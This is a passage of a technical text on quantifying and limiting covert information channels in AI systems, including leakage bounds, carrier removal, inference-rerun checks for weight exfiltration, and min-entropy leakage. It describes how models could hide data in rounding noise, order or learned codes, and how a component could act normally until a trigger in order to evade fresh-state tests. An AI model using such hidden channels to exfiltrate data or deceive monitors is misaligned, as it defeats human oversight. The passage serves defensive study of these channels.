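A designer may not know in advance how much noise a task can tolerate. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, let training decide. Their encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in its message and then draws the number at random. The training loss includes a penalty, weighted by β, on the right-hand side of

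$$I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here *D* is relative entropy, which also measures how detectable a hidden message is. The designer can choose any reference distribution *r*, such as a standard Gaussian. Computing the information exactly would require *p*(*z*), the distribution of messages over all inputs, which is hard to calculate. Using *r* instead overstates the information by *D*(*p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*)), which is never negative, so the right-hand side is always an upper limit.

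Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a message of 256 numbers. The error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network, so a moderate penalty improved accuracy. Errors rose sharply once the penalty pushed the information in the message below log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the amount needed to identify which of the ten digits an image shows. The best results came at roughly 10 to 100 bits, so a developer who chose β for accuracy alone would leave room for a good deal of other information.

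The penalty gives an upper bound only if the encoder is random and its distribution is known. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that most lower bounds on mutual information are easier to use because they do not require knowing that distribution. As β approaches zero, the encoder becomes nearly deterministic and the upper bound becomes very loose.

The bound is also an average over inputs. Developers estimate it from a sample, so the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. A signal sent only on rare inputs adds almost nothing to the average. A designer can get a stronger guarantee by capping *D* for every possible input, since the capacity can't exceed that cap. With noise of power 1 and the power limit from the 29-bit example, the cap is 29.5 bits, almost the same as the Gaussian formula gives.

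Almudévar and colleagues applied a similar penalty to each concept score. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about relevant facts outside the concept list that the scores removed:

| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
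| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, most of the model's accuracy evidently came from leakage. On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points and removed only about a third of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for such varied images.

### Removing the carrier

Sometimes a designer can remove the feature that carries a signal. Gligor describes computers that number new programs consecutively. A receiver that starts two programs can tell from their numbers whether the sender started another in between, which gives a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning unused numbers at random makes the channel negligible and adds almost no overhead.

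Other remedies waste more computing capacity. Programs that run at the same time on different processors can signal by competing for shared hardware. A system can prevent such signals between security levels by running only programs of the same level at the same time. But if every waiting program has a different level, all the processors except one are idle.

Components of a neural network can pass information through the order of items, so order is an obvious carrier to remove. Ten documents can come in 3,628,800 orders, so a component that chooses their order can send up to 21.8 bits. If the order shouldn't matter, the interface can sort the documents by a fixed rule. It can also shuffle them, as in the experiment that exposed the expert-choice leak, provided that the receiver can't predict the shuffle. Sorting fails if the sender controls what the interface sorts by, such as a title it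 writes.

Fixed schedules and resets also limit what components can pass to each other. A component that must send one message per token can't signal by staying silent. Clearing a component's hidden state between customers prevents it from carrying information from one to the next, though this also erases anything useful it had worked out.

Each of these methods reduces the capacity of a particular carrier to zero, but none guarantees anything about carriers the designer missed. Browne's entropy conservation law is meant to detect those.

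### Recomputing the message

Much of what varies in a message has to stay, such as the words of an answer. An inspector can then work out what the component should have sent and treat any unexplained variation as a possible channel. If *S* is the secret, *M* the message and *E* everything the inspector used to predict the message, then

$$I(S;M\mid E) \le H(M\mid E)$$

If *E* fully determines the message, the message can reveal nothing beyond *E*.

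Language models are harder to predict because they choose tokens partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with this by rerunning the model with the same seed. If nobody tampered with the original output, the rerun should choose nearly the same tokens. A few may differ because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The paper models these rounding differences as a probability distribution, so an inspector can compare the actual output with it.

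Someone could still hide data in choices that look like ordinary rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that this remaining channel can carry roughly 0.1 bit per token. That is very little for one answer, but it adds up to about 100,000 bits over a million tokens.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to close this gap. The operator reports the conditions that affect rounding, including how many requests the machine processed together. With this information, the researchers could predict outputs exactly on several generations of Nvidia chips. Any difference from the predicted output then counts as a failure, although the check still requires compute for the rerun.

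A rerun compares a model only with itself, so it can't detect a code that the model learned in training. For example, rerunning the map-making network in CycleGAN would reproduce the hidden photograph exactly. To detect a learned code, the inspector needs an independent idea of what the message should be. In the invoice system, the inspector could check the date against the original invoice, but that wouldn't show why the intake model wrote the parts of the date in a particular order. Given how often each order occurs, the choice of order could still carry up to 0.81 bit per invoice.

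### Why a failed probe is not a bound

Message length and capped noise limit what can cross before anyone runs the system. Published leakage figures often come from a probe trained to find the information. If *A* is the fact that the probe looks for, the result is a lower bound:

$$I(A;Z) \ge H(A) - \text{the probe's average loss in bits}$$

A probe gives only a lower bound on leakage, so one that does no better than chance doesn't rule leakage out. For example, a probe that takes a weighted sum of the outputs would miss an exact parity code entirely. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) warns that methods that train a second model to detect a dependence can systematically underestimate it if that model has the wrong form or too little training.

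Almudévar and colleagues' 0.0% on MPI3D is an estimate of this kind. They trained one classifier to predict the unlisted fact from the concepts alone and another to predict it from the concepts and the scores, then compared the two losses. Either loss may be too high, so the difference could be too large or too small.

Where the inspector measures also matters. By the same method, the two models that pass only 0s and 1s had leakage of 24–28% on MPI3D, but this was measured in the numbers before rounding, most of which never reached the classifier.

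### Why small samples exaggerate leakage

An inspector can avoid probes by counting how often each message occurs with each fact, but a small sample makes mutual information look larger than it is. Suppose an inspector checks 40 invoices:

| | "March 3" | "3 March" |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 7 | 3 |
| Known supplier | 13 | 17 |

The two date orders appear 20 times each, so the uncertainty about the order is 1 bit. The uncertainty is 0.881 bit among new suppliers and 0.987 bit among known ones, a weighted average of 0.961 bit. The calculated mutual information between date order and whether the supplier is new is the difference, 0.039 bit.

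Some of this is probably chance. Even if the order had nothing to do with the supplier, the counts would seldom match perfectly, and any mismatch looks like information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the average excess for a table with *r* rows, *s* columns and *n* observations. In bits, it is approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n\ln 2} = \frac{1 \times 1}{2 \times 40 \times 0.693} \approx 0.018$$

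Subtracting this leaves 0.021 bit. That doesn't prove there is a channel either, because a table with no real connection would give 0.039 bit or more about one time in seven.

The problem gets worse when an inspector checks several outputs together, which is necessary to detect joint codes. For the same number of invoices, a table of eight formatting patterns and eight kinds of supplier has 49 times the bias of a two-by-two table. Correcting for the bias works only if the table is reasonably full. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction averaged 0.11 bits where there was plenty of data. Where data was sparse, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced results as low as −3.2 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative. Other standard corrections were also wrong in these cases, but their errors were less obvious.

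An uncorrected figure tends to err on the safe side by being too high, but it isn't an upper bound, since the sample may have missed a rare signal.

### Success in one guess

Mutual information also has a weakness that more data can't fix. Like capacity, it describes the long run, whereas an attacker may see only one or a few outputs, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives an example in which mutual information ranks two programs the wrong way round. For a random 64-bit secret, the figures are:

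| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | The whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise only that it isn't | The last 9 bits |
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the secret in one try | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

Program A is much more dangerous to anyone who can't afford a single correct guess, yet it has the lower mutual information. Smith proposes min-entropy leakage instead:

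$$\log_2 \frac{V(X\mid Y)}{V(X)}$$

*V*(*X*) is the chance that the attacker's best guess is right before seeing the output, and *V*(*X* | *Y*) is the average chance afterwards. In the invoice system with 10% formatting errors, the chance that the best guess about whether a supplier is new is right rises from 75% to 90%, so the leakage is log₂(0.90/0.75), or 0.26 bit.

No single number describes every threat. Smith considers a third program that always reveals everything except the last three bits and has almost the same min-entropy leakage as Program A. The third program is worse if the attacker gets several guesses, but Program A may be worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because Program A's output shows the attacker when it is safe to guess.

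Min-entropy leakage has its own version of capacity, which Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, call min-capacity:

$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y\mid x)$$

For a date order with 10% errors, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the min-capacity is 0.85 bit, while the ordinary capacity is 0.53 bit. Because the sum is 1.8, seeing the date order can multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 1.8, whatever the attacker knew before. The same limit applies to other goals, such as guessing within several tries or getting close to the answer.

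This gives discrete messages an advantage over noise. A message with *M* possible values has a min-capacity of at most log₂ *M*, so its length limits both min-capacity and mutual information. For example, a 3-bit message can raise the chance of a correct guess at most eightfold. The Gaussian formula limits only mutual information, and the min-capacity of a noisy interface can be considerably higher than that limit.

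A ratio of probabilities can mislead too. Alvim and colleagues imagine a database with random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and a program that reveals one of them. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which makes no practical difference. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the guesser can choose which user, rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both increases count as 10 bits of leakage, so Alvim and colleagues also measure the difference between the probabilities before and after the program runs.

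Chothia and Kawamoto (2014), in *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage*, find that estimating min-entropy leakage usually takes many more trial runs than estimating mutual information, and that the estimates again tend to be too high. They therefore calculate a range that should contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The top of that range is a useful upper limit if the runs are independent and the system's later inputs resemble those in the test.

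### Leakage over repeated use

A channel that leaks very little on ordinary inputs can still have a much larger capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a check on a random 64-bit password. One attempt reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because it will almost certainly fail. But the check has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches if the attacker tries a password they already think is 50% likely to be correct.

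Smith compares repeated password checks with a program that reveals whether a guess is too high. A single attempt with either one has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. After *k* attempts, however, the password check has at most *k* + 1 possible results, while the comparison can have 2*ᵏ*. Sixty-four comparisons are enough to find any 64-bit number, but 64 password checks are very unlikely to find it. Adding up the bits gives a valid upper limit on the total leakage in both cases, but the limit is far too high for the password check.

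*Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives a similar rule for how well an observer can tell two secrets apart. Suppose that switching from one secret to the other changes the probability of any outcome of a session by at most 0.001. After 200 sessions, the total change is at most 0.2, so an observer choosing between two equally likely secrets will be right at most 60% of the time. After 1,000 sessions, that limit reaches 100%.

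The limit of 0.001 has to hold regardless of what happened in earlier sessions. A component that behaved normally until it saw a particular message could pass tests that each began from a fresh state, yet exceed the limit in use. Resetting the component's state between sessions would prevent this. The designer also has to divide the leakage tolerable over a secret's lifetime by the expected number of uses, much as Gligor did with time for encryption keys.
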